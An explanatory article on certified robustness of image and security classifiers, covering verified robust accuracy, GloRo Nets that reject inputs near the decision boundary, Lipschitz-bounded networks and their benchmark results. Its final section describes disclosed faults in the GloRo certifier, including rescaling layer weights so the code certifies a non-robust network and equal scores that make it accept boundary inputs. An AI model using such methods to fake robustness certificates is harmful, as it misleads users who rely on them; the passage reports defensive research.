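# Robustness guarantees for classifiers that do not depend on a test set: rejecting unstable inputs and ignoring attackable features

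## Why a test set cannot guarantee robustness

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a web page "malicious" or "benign". Most classifiers compute a score first. With two classes, a single score is enough, and the answer is "malicious" if the score reaches a threshold and "benign" otherwise. With more classes, there is one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is where the answer switches from one class to another.

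A trained classifier can be very accurate and still change its answer when someone slightly alters the input. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Robustness means that such changes do not alter the answer. Researchers usually report it as a percentage of a test set, a collection of labelled examples held back from training.

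Some researchers seek a guarantee that covers every input the classifier could receive. One way is to let the classifier reject (decline to classify) inputs on which its answer is unstable. Another is to limit how its output responds to attackable features, the parts of an input that an attacker can easily change. The reason for both approaches is that a percentage measured on a test set does not guarantee robustness on other inputs.

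### Local robustness and verified robust accuracy

Whether a change to an input counts as "slight" depends on the measure of distance. An input is a list of numbers, called features. The ℓ0 distance between two inputs counts the features that differ, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the differences, ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the size of the largest single difference. For example, the distance between (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.7) is 2 in ℓ0, 0.3 in ℓ1, about 0.22 in ℓ2 and 0.2 in ℓ∞.

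Fix one of these measures and a radius ε, the largest change under consideration. A classifier F is locally robust at an input x if, for every x′,

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

Here x stays fixed and only x′ varies. The definition does not involve the correct class, so a classifier can be locally robust at an input it misclassifies.

A certifier is a program that tries to prove this property at a given input. It is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. A sound certifier may still fail to find a proof for a robust input, and this is common for neural networks because deciding exactly whether an input is robust is NP-complete. Verified robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly and a sound certifier proves locally robust.

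Mangal and colleagues prove that if inputs come from a distribution D and an attacker may move each of them by up to ε, the classifier's accuracy on the attacked inputs is at least its verified robust accuracy on D. An input counts towards verified robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly and no permitted change alters that label, so the label is still correct after the attack. The theorem assumes that the true class does not change within ε of an input, and that inputs of different true classes lie at least 2ε apart.

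A test set gives only an estimate of the figure for D. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value for 10,000 independent examples, at 95% confidence. For 100 examples the margin is almost 14 points, and because certifying is slow, some evaluations use only 100. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits that differed only in the random seed. All reached about 99.4% test accuracy. At a radius of 0.007, the certifier proved robustness for an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks.

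Le and Cao then split the 100 images in half and tested whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On the digits they did, with a correlation of at least 0.966. On photographs of the Martian surface, which the networks had to classify by whether they showed frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. The test used only ten networks and fifty images per half, and noise lowers a correlation when the networks differ little, as they did on the Mars images. Still, both halves came from the same source, which should make performance easier to predict than on data from a different source.

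### Inputs that do not resemble the test set

The theorem about verified robust accuracy assumes that the test set and the inputs the classifier will later receive come from the same distribution D. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) object that this is rarely true for security classifiers. They work on detectors for spam and for cryptojacking (web pages that secretly use a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency).

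One reason is that data shift. Malware changes as attackers find new exploits and defenders patch old ones, so a detector's inputs drift away from the examples its developers collected. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes this drift as violating the basic machine learning assumption that training and test data share one distribution.

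The other is that a real attacker can choose the starting point. In the theorem, the attacker receives a typical input and may move it by ε. A real attacker can also look for a new input, unlike anything in the test set, where local robustness fails. Even if 95% of test examples are provably robust, this attacker needs only one input that is not. Malware authors have a way to search for one, since they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, according to *Trident* (2026), a system for malware detection.

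Measurements of how much robustness survives a shift vary widely. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to withstand attacks and tested them on kinds of images that were absent from training. On TerraIncognita, a benchmark of wildlife photographs, accuracy under a strong set of attacks was 52.85% on the familiar kinds of images and 3.96% on the new kind. Even without attacks, accuracy fell from 71.62% to 27.53%.

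Certified robustness transferred much better to new data in another of their experiments, which used randomized smoothing, a method that adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common answer. The average radius that they could certify shrank by only about 6% when they moved between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, but it shrank about four times as much when they moved to tissue images from an unseen hospital. Networks that were more robust on familiar data were also more robust on new data, so a test set does provide evidence. But visual similarity between old and new images did not predict the size of the loss, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether it will be small or large.

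Chen and colleagues also found a gap between test accuracy and robustness without any shift in the data. They trained neural networks to satisfy desired properties around the training examples. One cryptojacking detector's suspicion score was never supposed to fall when a suspicious feature increased. The detector's test accuracy was 99.8%, but an automated search still found a pair of inputs that violated this property.

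Verifiers still rely on test sets partly because nobody can formally describe which inputs matter. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives this as the reason for checking the neighbourhoods of test examples instead. Global properties are also harder to verify on large networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that tools for local robustness handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier tools for global properties handle tens.

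### No useful classifier is robust everywhere

The obvious remedy is to demand local robustness at every point. This is strict global robustness: for all pairs of inputs v and x,

‖x − v‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = F(v).

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that, for any ε above zero, no classifier on real-valued features is locally robust at every input unless it gives the same answer to everything. On the straight line between an input classified as a and one classified as b, the answer must change at some point z. However small ε is, the ball of radius ε around z contains inputs with different answers, so the classifier is not locally robust at z.

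The same result follows from dividing the line from a to b into steps no longer than ε. Strict global robustness requires the two ends of each step to have the same class, so a and b must have the same class too. This is a contradiction, because we chose a and b to have different classes. If a and b are 10 apart and ε is 0.01, the line divides into 1,000 steps.

The same problem arises when features are whole numbers or categories. Under the ℓ0 distance, a radius below 1 allows no change, so the property holds trivially, but a radius of 1 lets an attacker change one feature. With m features, an input of class a can be turned into an input of class b in at most m steps by replacing one feature at a time, and at least one of those steps changes the class. The same argument applies to features rounded to a grid once ε is at least one grid step.

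Izza and Marques-Silva tested whether 13 binarized neural networks could give different answers to two close inputs. The internal values of these networks take only two levels, which makes them easier for logic solvers to handle. Eight of the networks classified handwritten digits and five classified small colour images. The test encoded two copies of each network and used a solver to search for a pair of close inputs with different answers. The solver found such a pair for all 13 networks, even when the two inputs could differ in only one value. Most searches took seconds, and the longest took 158 seconds.

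That search did not require the inputs to look like digits or photographs, and the proof likewise counts every point on the line between a and b as a possible input. If the possible inputs formed separate clusters more than ε apart, one for each class, the proof could not build its chain from a to b, and the property could hold. Izza and Marques-Silva suggest ruling out impossible inputs, such as records with contradictory ages, but leave this to future work. For images or programs, it would require a formal description of the possible inputs, which nobody has.

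### Does the proof sink certification?

Izza and Marques-Silva mainly criticise VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. Its organisers sample inputs at random from existing datasets and check whether a network is robust at those inputs. The network looks robust unless the sample includes a point near the decision boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so."

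They extend this argument to certified robustness. Under a widely used definition, a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input, one can obtain a guarantee that its answer is constant in some region around that input. No such region exists for an input on the decision boundary. They also reject sampling from an estimated distribution as a guarantee, since the estimate rests on a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and an unlikely input can still occur.

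The criticism is correct about the claim "this network is robust", but not about "this network is robust at x", which concerns only x and its neighbours. The proof shows that the property fails at some other input z, so the claim about x remains true, provided that the certifier is sound. Soundness is a real concern, since the 2025 competition report counts 437 results from one tool, SobolBox, that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Izza and Marques-Silva correctly write that success at selected points does not amount to robustness at all points.

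A deployed system can also avoid sampling by running the certifier on each input as it arrives. If the check succeeds, the system returns the class. Otherwise it returns ⊥, an extra output that means "rejected". Mangal and colleagues explain what this guarantees. Suppose the system accepts x, and an attacker made x by changing some original input by at most ε. The original is then within ε of x, so the certificate at x guarantees that both have the same class, and the attack has not changed the classifier's output. The guarantee holds for any input distribution. It does require a fast certifier, and methods that take up to five minutes per image are too slow. GloRo Nets certify quickly by using a bound on the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input.

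*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) includes rejection in the definition of robustness. Any two inputs within ε of each other must have the same class, unless the classifier rejects at least one of them by outputting ⊥. A classifier that rejects everything satisfies this definition, but so can one with several classes, because the walk from a to b now passes through rejected inputs and no single step joins the two classes.

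An accepted answer can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class, and does not show whether the class is right or whether someone has already tampered with the input. Their example is a useless classifier that gives every input the same class with the same confidence, so that every input gets a certificate. This is compatible with the guarantee of Mangal and colleagues, which covers only attackers who stay within ε. An attacker who moves an input further can reach a point that has a valid certificate for the wrong class.

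### A classifier with one feature

The smallest example in Izza and Marques-Silva has one feature and five training points: 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. A standard machine learning library fitted the rule "answer 1 if 0.93198992·x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0", which places the threshold at x = 0.69459. The rule classifies all five points correctly. The point closest to the threshold is 0.7, about 0.0054 away, so every training point is locally robust for any smaller radius.

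| Radius ε | Training points that are locally robust | Inputs where local robustness fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 of 5 | about 0.690 to 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 4 of 5 (0.7 fails) | about 0.645 to 0.745 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 5 (0.4 and 0.7 fail) | about 0.395 to 0.995 |

At a radius of 0.005, verified robust accuracy on these points is 100%. But the classifier assigns 0.694 to class 0 and 0.695 to class 1, and an input exactly at the threshold changes class if it decreases at all. If inputs in deployment were spread evenly between 0.69 and 0.70, only about 4% would be locally robust at that radius.

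The classifier can fix this by rejecting (returning ⊥ for) every input within 0.05 of the threshold, from about 0.645 to 0.745. Any accepted input of class 0 is then more than 0.1 away from any accepted input of class 1, so no change of 0.1 or less can turn one answer into the other. This holds for all real numbers, including those that nobody has sampled. However, the classifier now rejects the training point 0.7, which it previously classified correctly. Rejecting only inputs within 0.005 of the threshold would keep that point but protect only against changes of up to 0.01. An attacker can also still push an accepted input into the rejected range, for example from 0.76 to 0.74, so that the classifier rejects it instead of giving an answer.

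The other repair changes the threat model, the list of changes that the attacker is assumed able to make. Suppose the input has a second feature that an attacker can set to anything, and the classifier computes its score from the first feature alone. For any fixed value of the first feature, even 0.69459, changing the second by any amount leaves the answer the same, so the classifier does not need to reject any inputs. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because a walk that alters only the second feature stays in one class. The classifier loses any accuracy the second feature could have added, and it has no protection against small changes to the first.

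In both repairs, the classifier's usefulness depends on which inputs it receives, but its guarantee does not. The separation of 0.1 follows from the rule itself, while the rejection rate of one in five was measured on five training points. If deployed inputs all fell between 0.65 and 0.74, the classifier would reject every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. The same is true of larger systems. Chen and colleagues verify, for all inputs, limits on how attackable features can affect a score, but they measure accuracy on a random 30% of their cryptojacking data, 1,200 web pages. The limits will hold even if new kinds of pages lower that accuracy after deployment.

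## GloRo Nets: rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

The one-feature classifier could reject inputs near its threshold because the threshold was a single known number. A neural network's decision boundary can't be described so simply, and checking exactly whether it passes within ε of an input is usually too slow. Leino and colleagues' GloRo Nets (short for "globally-robust networks") instead limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the top score is far enough ahead of the others, the boundary must be more than ε away, and the network classifies the input. Otherwise, it rejects the input.

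### What global robustness requires

Let F be an ordinary classifier and F̄ a version of it that can also output ⊥. F̄ is globally robust at radius ε if, for all pairs of inputs x₁ and x₂,

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε implies F̄(x₁) = F̄(x₂), or F̄(x₁) = ⊥, or F̄(x₂) = ⊥.

A useful classifier can satisfy this only if it can output ⊥. A band of rejected inputs can then separate the classes, so that any two accepted inputs with different answers are more than ε apart.

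Under this definition, an attacker can still start from a rejected input. The one-feature classifier, which rejects everything within 0.05 of its threshold at 0.69459, is globally robust at radius 0.1. It rejects 0.69, which the original rule puts in class 0, but adding 0.1 gives 0.79, which it accepts as class 1. To rule this out, F must be locally robust at the full radius ε wherever F̄ gives an answer. GloRo Nets can provide either guarantee, depending on the radius they use to decide what to reject.

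### Bounding how fast the scores change

A GloRo Net computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i. The number Kᵢ is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of fᵢ if, for all x₁ and x₂,

|fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)| ≤ Kᵢ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that makes this true. If it is 3, then moving the input by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.3, wherever the move starts. Any number above 3 is also a valid bound, but using it gives smaller certified radii.

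Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) note in *LiST* that computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. An upper bound takes much less computation, because a network is a chain of simple steps, called layers, and each layer's constant is easy to find. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights learned in training. Such a layer's Lipschitz constant under the ℓ2 distance is the matrix's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Between these layers are activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so its constant is 1.

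If one layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they can stretch it by at most 6. For a network of k layers h¹ to hᵏ, the same reasoning gives

K ≤ ‖h¹‖ · ‖h²‖ · … · ‖hᵏ‖.

This product can be much larger than the true constant. Suppose the first layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the bound is 4. But together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the certified radius is four times too small. The bound is loose because the layers stretch in different directions, and the product is exact only when they all stretch in the same one.

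GloRo Nets find each norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. The weights don't change after training, so a developer computes the bound only once. Certifying an input then takes one ordinary run of the network.

### The reject score

Suppose F picks class j for an input x because fⱼ(x) is the highest score. Moving x by at most ε can lower fⱼ by at most Kⱼε and raise a rival score fᵢ by at most Kᵢε. The gap between them can shrink by at most (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε. A GloRo Net therefore adds one more score, for the reject class:

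f⊥(x) = the maximum, over all classes i other than j, of fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

The network outputs whichever class has the highest score, and ⊥ competes like any other class.

Suppose an input has scores 5.0, 3.2 and 1.0, and each score has a Lipschitz bound of 1. At radius 0.5, the bounds for the two lower-scoring classes are 3.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.2 and 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0. The reject score is the larger value, 4.2, which is below 5.0, so the network predicts the first class. At radius 1.0, the reject score is 3.2 + 2 × 1.0 = 5.2, so the network rejects the input. The reject score reaches 5.0 at a radius of (5.0 − 3.2) / 2 = 0.9, which is the largest radius the network can certify for this input.

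A class other than the runner-up can cause a rejection. If the third score had a Lipschitz bound of 8, it would contribute 1.0 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 at radius 0.5, and the network would reject the input even though the third score is far below the top score.

Theorem 1 in the GloRo paper states that if the network gives an answer other than ⊥ at x, then F gives the same answer at x and is locally robust there at radius ε. The first part holds because the reject score is at least as high as every rival's score, so only F's own choice j can beat it. For the second part, let x′ be any input within ε of x. Then

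fᵢ(x′) ≤ fᵢ(x) + Kᵢε < fⱼ(x) − Kⱼε ≤ fⱼ(x′).

The middle step holds because fⱼ(x) is above the reject score. Class j therefore still has the highest score at x′.

Theorem 2 extends this to pairs of inputs, showing that a GloRo Net that uses ε/2 in its reject score is globally robust at radius ε. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are at most ε apart and the network classifies both without rejecting either, assigning them classes c₁ and c₂. Their midpoint m is at most ε/2 from each. By Theorem 1, F gives m the same class as both x₁ and x₂, so c₁ = c₂. The proof only needs F to be defined at m, so it holds even if the network rejects m or if m could not occur as an input, as may be the case for the average of two photographs.

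The operator can therefore choose between two guarantees. With ε/2 in the reject score, accepted inputs of different classes are more than ε apart. With the full ε, they are more than 2ε apart and the guarantee also covers attacks that start from a rejected input, but more inputs are rejected. If ε is 1.5, the example input passes with ε/2, where the reject score is 4.7, but fails with the full ε, where the score is 6.2. Published figures for verified robust accuracy at radius ε use the full ε.

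Adding Kᵢ and Kⱼ assumes that the same input change can make one score fall as fast as possible and the other rise as fast as possible. This may be impossible, so Leino and colleagues also give a version that bounds the gap fⱼ − fᵢ directly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on this family of networks, describes a common shortcut. If the vector of all the scores moves by at most L per unit of input change, the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2 · L per unit. If L is 1 in the example, the certified radius is 1.8 / √2, or about 1.27, instead of 0.9. An L of 1 is a stricter condition than a constant of 1 for each score, because the vector of three such scores can have a larger constant.

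Both theorems assume exact arithmetic and correct norms. Some certifiers have had bugs in their code, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes how rounding can invalidate a certificate.

### Training with the reject class

The construction works for any network with a known Lipschitz bound, but an ordinary network would reject almost every input. Leino and colleagues computed a bound of about 12 million for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. With that bound, a score gap of 10 certifies a radius of less than one millionth.

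GloRo training reduces the network's Lipschitz bounds by treating ⊥ as an extra class that is never the right answer. Training normally adjusts the weights to raise the correct class's score above the others. In GloRo training, the correct class's score must also exceed the score of ⊥, which training can achieve by widening the gap between the correct class and the others or by lowering the Lipschitz bounds. The bounds depend on the weights, so the same procedure that improves accuracy also reduces them.

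Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss with two terms. One rewards correct answers from the original classifier. The other penalises the difference between the original classifier's output and the output with ⊥ included, and this difference is large when ⊥ has a high score. A weight λ balances the two terms, and raising it gradually during training often helped. For handwritten digits, they also trained at a slightly larger radius (1.74) than the one they tested at (1.58).

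Running the power method to convergence after every update would be slow. Training for the best GloRo Nets ran five steps per update, starting each time from the previous result. The estimate can be wrong during training, as long as the final certificates use norms from a power method that has converged.

On CIFAR-10, this training lowered the bound from about 12 million to 15.8. A score gap of about 2.2 is then enough to certify a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports a similar effect for networks that reconstruct images sent over a noisy wireless channel. For these networks, the certificate is an upper limit on the average pixel error. Ordinary training of the largest network gave limits above 1 at every noise level, which are useless. Further training with the GloRo method lowered the limit to 0.85 on a noisy channel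 (10 dB) and 0.08 on a clear one (30 dB). At 30 dB, the training reduced the smallest network's image quality without improving its limit.

### Why one bound for all inputs can be enough

A network's global Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope anywhere. Certifying an input x only requires the steepest slope within ε of x, called the local Lipschitz constant. The local constant is never larger than the global one and is often much smaller, because a network can be steep in one region and nearly flat in another. However, the certifier has to estimate it again for every input. Earlier researchers had concluded that global bounds were too loose to be useful.

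Theorem 3 shows that a global bound need not certify fewer points than local bounds. If a classifier certifies every input in a finite set S at radius ε using local constants, then there is another classifier that gives the same answers on S and certifies all of S at radius ε using its global constant.

The proof constructs a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest point in S. Two points of S with different classes must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would need to have both classes. Each point on the classifier's decision boundary is equally far from two points of S with different classes, and no point of S is closer to it, so the boundary is more than ε away from every point of S. The score g(x) is the distance from x to this boundary divided by ε, positive for one class and negative for the other. Moving x by some amount changes its distance to the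 boundary by at most that amount, so the Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1/ε. At every point of S the score is above 1 or below −1, which is enough to certify radius ε.

The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but training may not find it. Even if it did, the product of layer norms could be far above the true constant. The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy outside the finite set S. The constructed classifier copies the label of the nearest known example, which is often wrong for photographs.

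Leino and colleagues measured how far their networks fell short of this ideal by searching for pairs of inputs between which the scores change fastest. On CIFAR-10, the steepest slope they found was 11.0, so the true global constant lies between 11.0 and 15.8. Near test images, the steepest slope they found averaged only 3.7. If the true constant were 11.0 and the certifier used it, verified robust accuracy would rise from 58% to about 64%.

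### The 2021 results

The 2021 experiments used small networks of at most ten layers and measured distance in ℓ2. MNIST contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 1.58 on MNIST can turn two pixels from black to white, but not three. The radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 is much smaller. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, alters each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

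Leino and colleagues compared GloRo Nets mainly with two methods that also give deterministic guarantees. BCP, from 2020, uses local Lipschitz bounds. KW, from 2018, solves a simplified version of the exact verification problem. The comparison also included randomized smoothing, whose certificates hold only with high probability.

| Benchmark and ℓ2 radius | GloRo accuracy | GloRo verified | BCP verified | KW verified | Smoothing verified |
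|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 47.9% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | ran out of memory | 16.9% |

Here "accuracy" is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly without ⊥, and "verified" means verified robust accuracy.

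GloRo Nets beat BCP and KW on every benchmark, but part of the lead came from the activation function. The best GloRo Nets used MinMax, which takes numbers in pairs and outputs the larger and the smaller of each. MinMax has a Lipschitz constant of 1, as ReLU does, but it discards no information, whereas ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. With ReLU, which BCP and KW both used, GloRo Nets reached only 51.0% on CIFAR-10, about the same as BCP, and 15.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, which is worse than BCP. They still led on MNIST at radius 1.58, with 51.9%. Published CIFAR-10 results for two other methods, BCOP (58.7%) and Cayley (59.1%), were slightly higher than GloRo's, though they came from different networks and training set-ups.

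The gain in speed was larger. A GloRo Net certified the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for BCP, about 42 minutes for KW (on a different graphics card) and more than ten hours for randomized smoothing. This makes it practical to check every input as it arrives.

Leino and colleagues also tested the networks with a standard attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed to change the correct answer on 69.2% of test images, while the certificate covered 58.4%. The share of images on which the network is truly robust lies between these figures, so it may have rejected up to about 11% of the images unnecessarily.

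### Lipschitz-certified networks in 2025 and 2026

Most later work builds the limit into the network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the whole network does too, and the developer does not have to estimate a bound afterwards. The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length and so avoids most of the looseness in the product of norms. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such matrices: a penalty during training that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, a formula that turns any set of numbers into orthogonal weights, and a training procedure that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

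*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the last of these. Image networks normally combine neighbouring pixels through convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights across the image and take a lot of computation to keep orthogonal. Hu and colleagues prove that, when images wrap around at their edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly flipping the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some of its channels. Shifts need no weights, and the design scales to two billion parameters.

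The table gives ordinary accuracy and verified robust accuracy, which these papers call certified robust accuracy. For comparison, Hu and colleagues list results from the earlier networks LiResNet and BRONet (2025).

| Benchmark and ℓ2 radius | Network | Generated training images | Accuracy | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo (2021) | no | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
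| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | no | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been large. LipNeXt's accuracy of 92.7% is close to the 93.0% that Chiron and colleagues measured for a standard, unprotected network, although LipNeXt needed 512 million parameters and extra training images from an image generator. But the certificates cover only small changes to the input, and verified robust accuracy falls to 55.8% when the radius triples to 108/255.

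ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, remains much harder. Even at the small radius, LipNeXt certifies a correct answer for only 41.2% of test images, barely more than BRONet with generated data. The gain at radius 1 is larger, and bigger networks may add more. On a subset of 400 classes, making the network four times wider raised verified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while making it four times deeper added less than a percentage point. More data helps too, with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to verified robust accuracy.

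Randomized smoothing is still ahead on ImageNet at large radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certifying 32.7% of images at radius 1.5 with a noise-based method, and up to 72.3% accuracy without attacks. Hu and colleagues respond that smoothing needs thousands of network runs per image and can occasionally certify an input that is not robust, which they consider unacceptable where security depends on the certificate.

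Lipschitz methods also don't work on the standard transformer, the design behind most large AI models. Its central operation, attention, multiplies the input by itself, so its output can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. Researchers have built versions that limit this rate, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

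Even with a suitable design, developers must still choose how steep the network may be. Chiron and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different upper limits L on the Lipschitz constant while keeping the rest of the training the same.

| Limit L | Accuracy | Verified at 36/255 | Withstood attacks at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
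| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Multiplying all the scores by the same number after training doesn't change which inputs are certified, since the gap and L grow by the same factor. L matters during training because the loss depends on the size of the scores. A tight limit on L prevents the network from fitting sharp differences between classes, but a loose one lets it become accurate without separating them widely. At L = 128, the network withstood attacks on 32.8% of images at radius 0.5 but could be certified on only 0.8% at a radius less than a third as large. A system that rejects uncertified inputs would reject nearly every image, including many whose classification the attacks failed to change.

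### What an accepted answer does not guarantee

A certified answer can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that to certify correctness, the system would have to know the true class when the input arrives, which no current method comes close to doing.

Accuracy and verified robust accuracy do not determine how many inputs a network rejects. LipNeXt labels 92.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 81.7% are both correctly labeled and certified robust at radius 36/255. It therefore rejects 11.0% of the images despite labeling them correctly. It mislabels the remaining 7.3% and could reject all or none of these. Its rejection rate is therefore between 11.0% and 18.3%, and between zero and about 8% of its accepted answers are wrong. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives a rejection rate between 15.8% and 58.8%.

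The guarantee also covers only one measure of distance, ℓ2. Suppose a handwritten "1" is a vertical stroke 15 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 15 pixels off and 15 on, an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5, which is more than three times the largest MNIST radius in the 2021 experiments. A person would hardly notice the change. Cullen and colleagues make the same point about rotations and shifts in general. The guarantee is weak for ℓ∞ distance too, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 covers a simultaneous change to every pixel value only if each changes by less than one brightness step. The construction can be applied directly to ℓ∞, but Leino and colleagues found the product of layer norms too loose there.

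Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who can see the certified radius can skip the region within it when searching for an attack, because the predicted class doesn't change there. They advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

As with the one-feature classifier, the guarantee does not limit the share of new inputs that the network rejects. The network can also accept an input that resembles nothing in the training data, because such an input can still have a large gap. For example, the score of the classifier in the proof of Theorem 3 grows with distance from the boundary, so an input far from every known example can receive a larger certified radius than any of the examples.

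## Errors found in the GloRo certifier and a formally verified replacement

The GloRo theorems assume exact arithmetic and correct Lipschitz bounds, so the guarantee holds only if the program does the arithmetic and computes the bounds correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo Nets and found three faults, each of which makes it certify inputs that are not robust. Two were programming errors, which they reported to the developers. The third comes from rounding in computer arithmetic. They then wrote a new certifier and used a program verifier to prove its code sound.

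### Three faults

The first fault is in the code for the power method, which estimates each layer's norm. After each step, the code divides the method's vector by its length to bring it back to length 1. It first adds 10⁻⁹ to that length to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless when the weights are of ordinary size. But if a layer has a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one step shrinks a vector of length 1 to 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ leaves it with a length of about 0.09. The vector gets shorter with every further step. In a test with such a layer, the code estimated a norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

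An attacker can make this error much larger in a full-sized network by repeatedly halving every weight in one layer and doubling every weight in the next. This changes neither the network's outputs nor the true product of the norms. But the halved weights eventually become so small that the code greatly underestimates that layer's norm, which lowers the bound for the whole network.

Tobler and colleagues did this to an MNIST network that they had trained without trying to make it robust. Its accuracy was 98.45%, and the GloRo code reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. They searched for adversarial examples within that radius and found them for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the code had certified. The network was therefore robust on at most 13.2% of the images.

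Anyone who knew the published results might have been suspicious, since the best GloRo Net in 2021 reached only 62.8% at this radius. But an attacker could probably have stopped the halving earlier to get a more believable figure. Someone could then post a network online and falsely advertise it as robust, and users who checked it with the GloRo code would get the advertised number.

Exploiting the second fault requires control over only the input. The reject score is the maximum over all classes except the predicted one. To leave out the predicted class, the code sets its entry to minus infinity, but it does the same to any other class with an equal score. If all the scores are equal, the code excludes every class, so the reject score is minus infinity and the network accepts the input at every radius, even though the input lies on the decision boundary.

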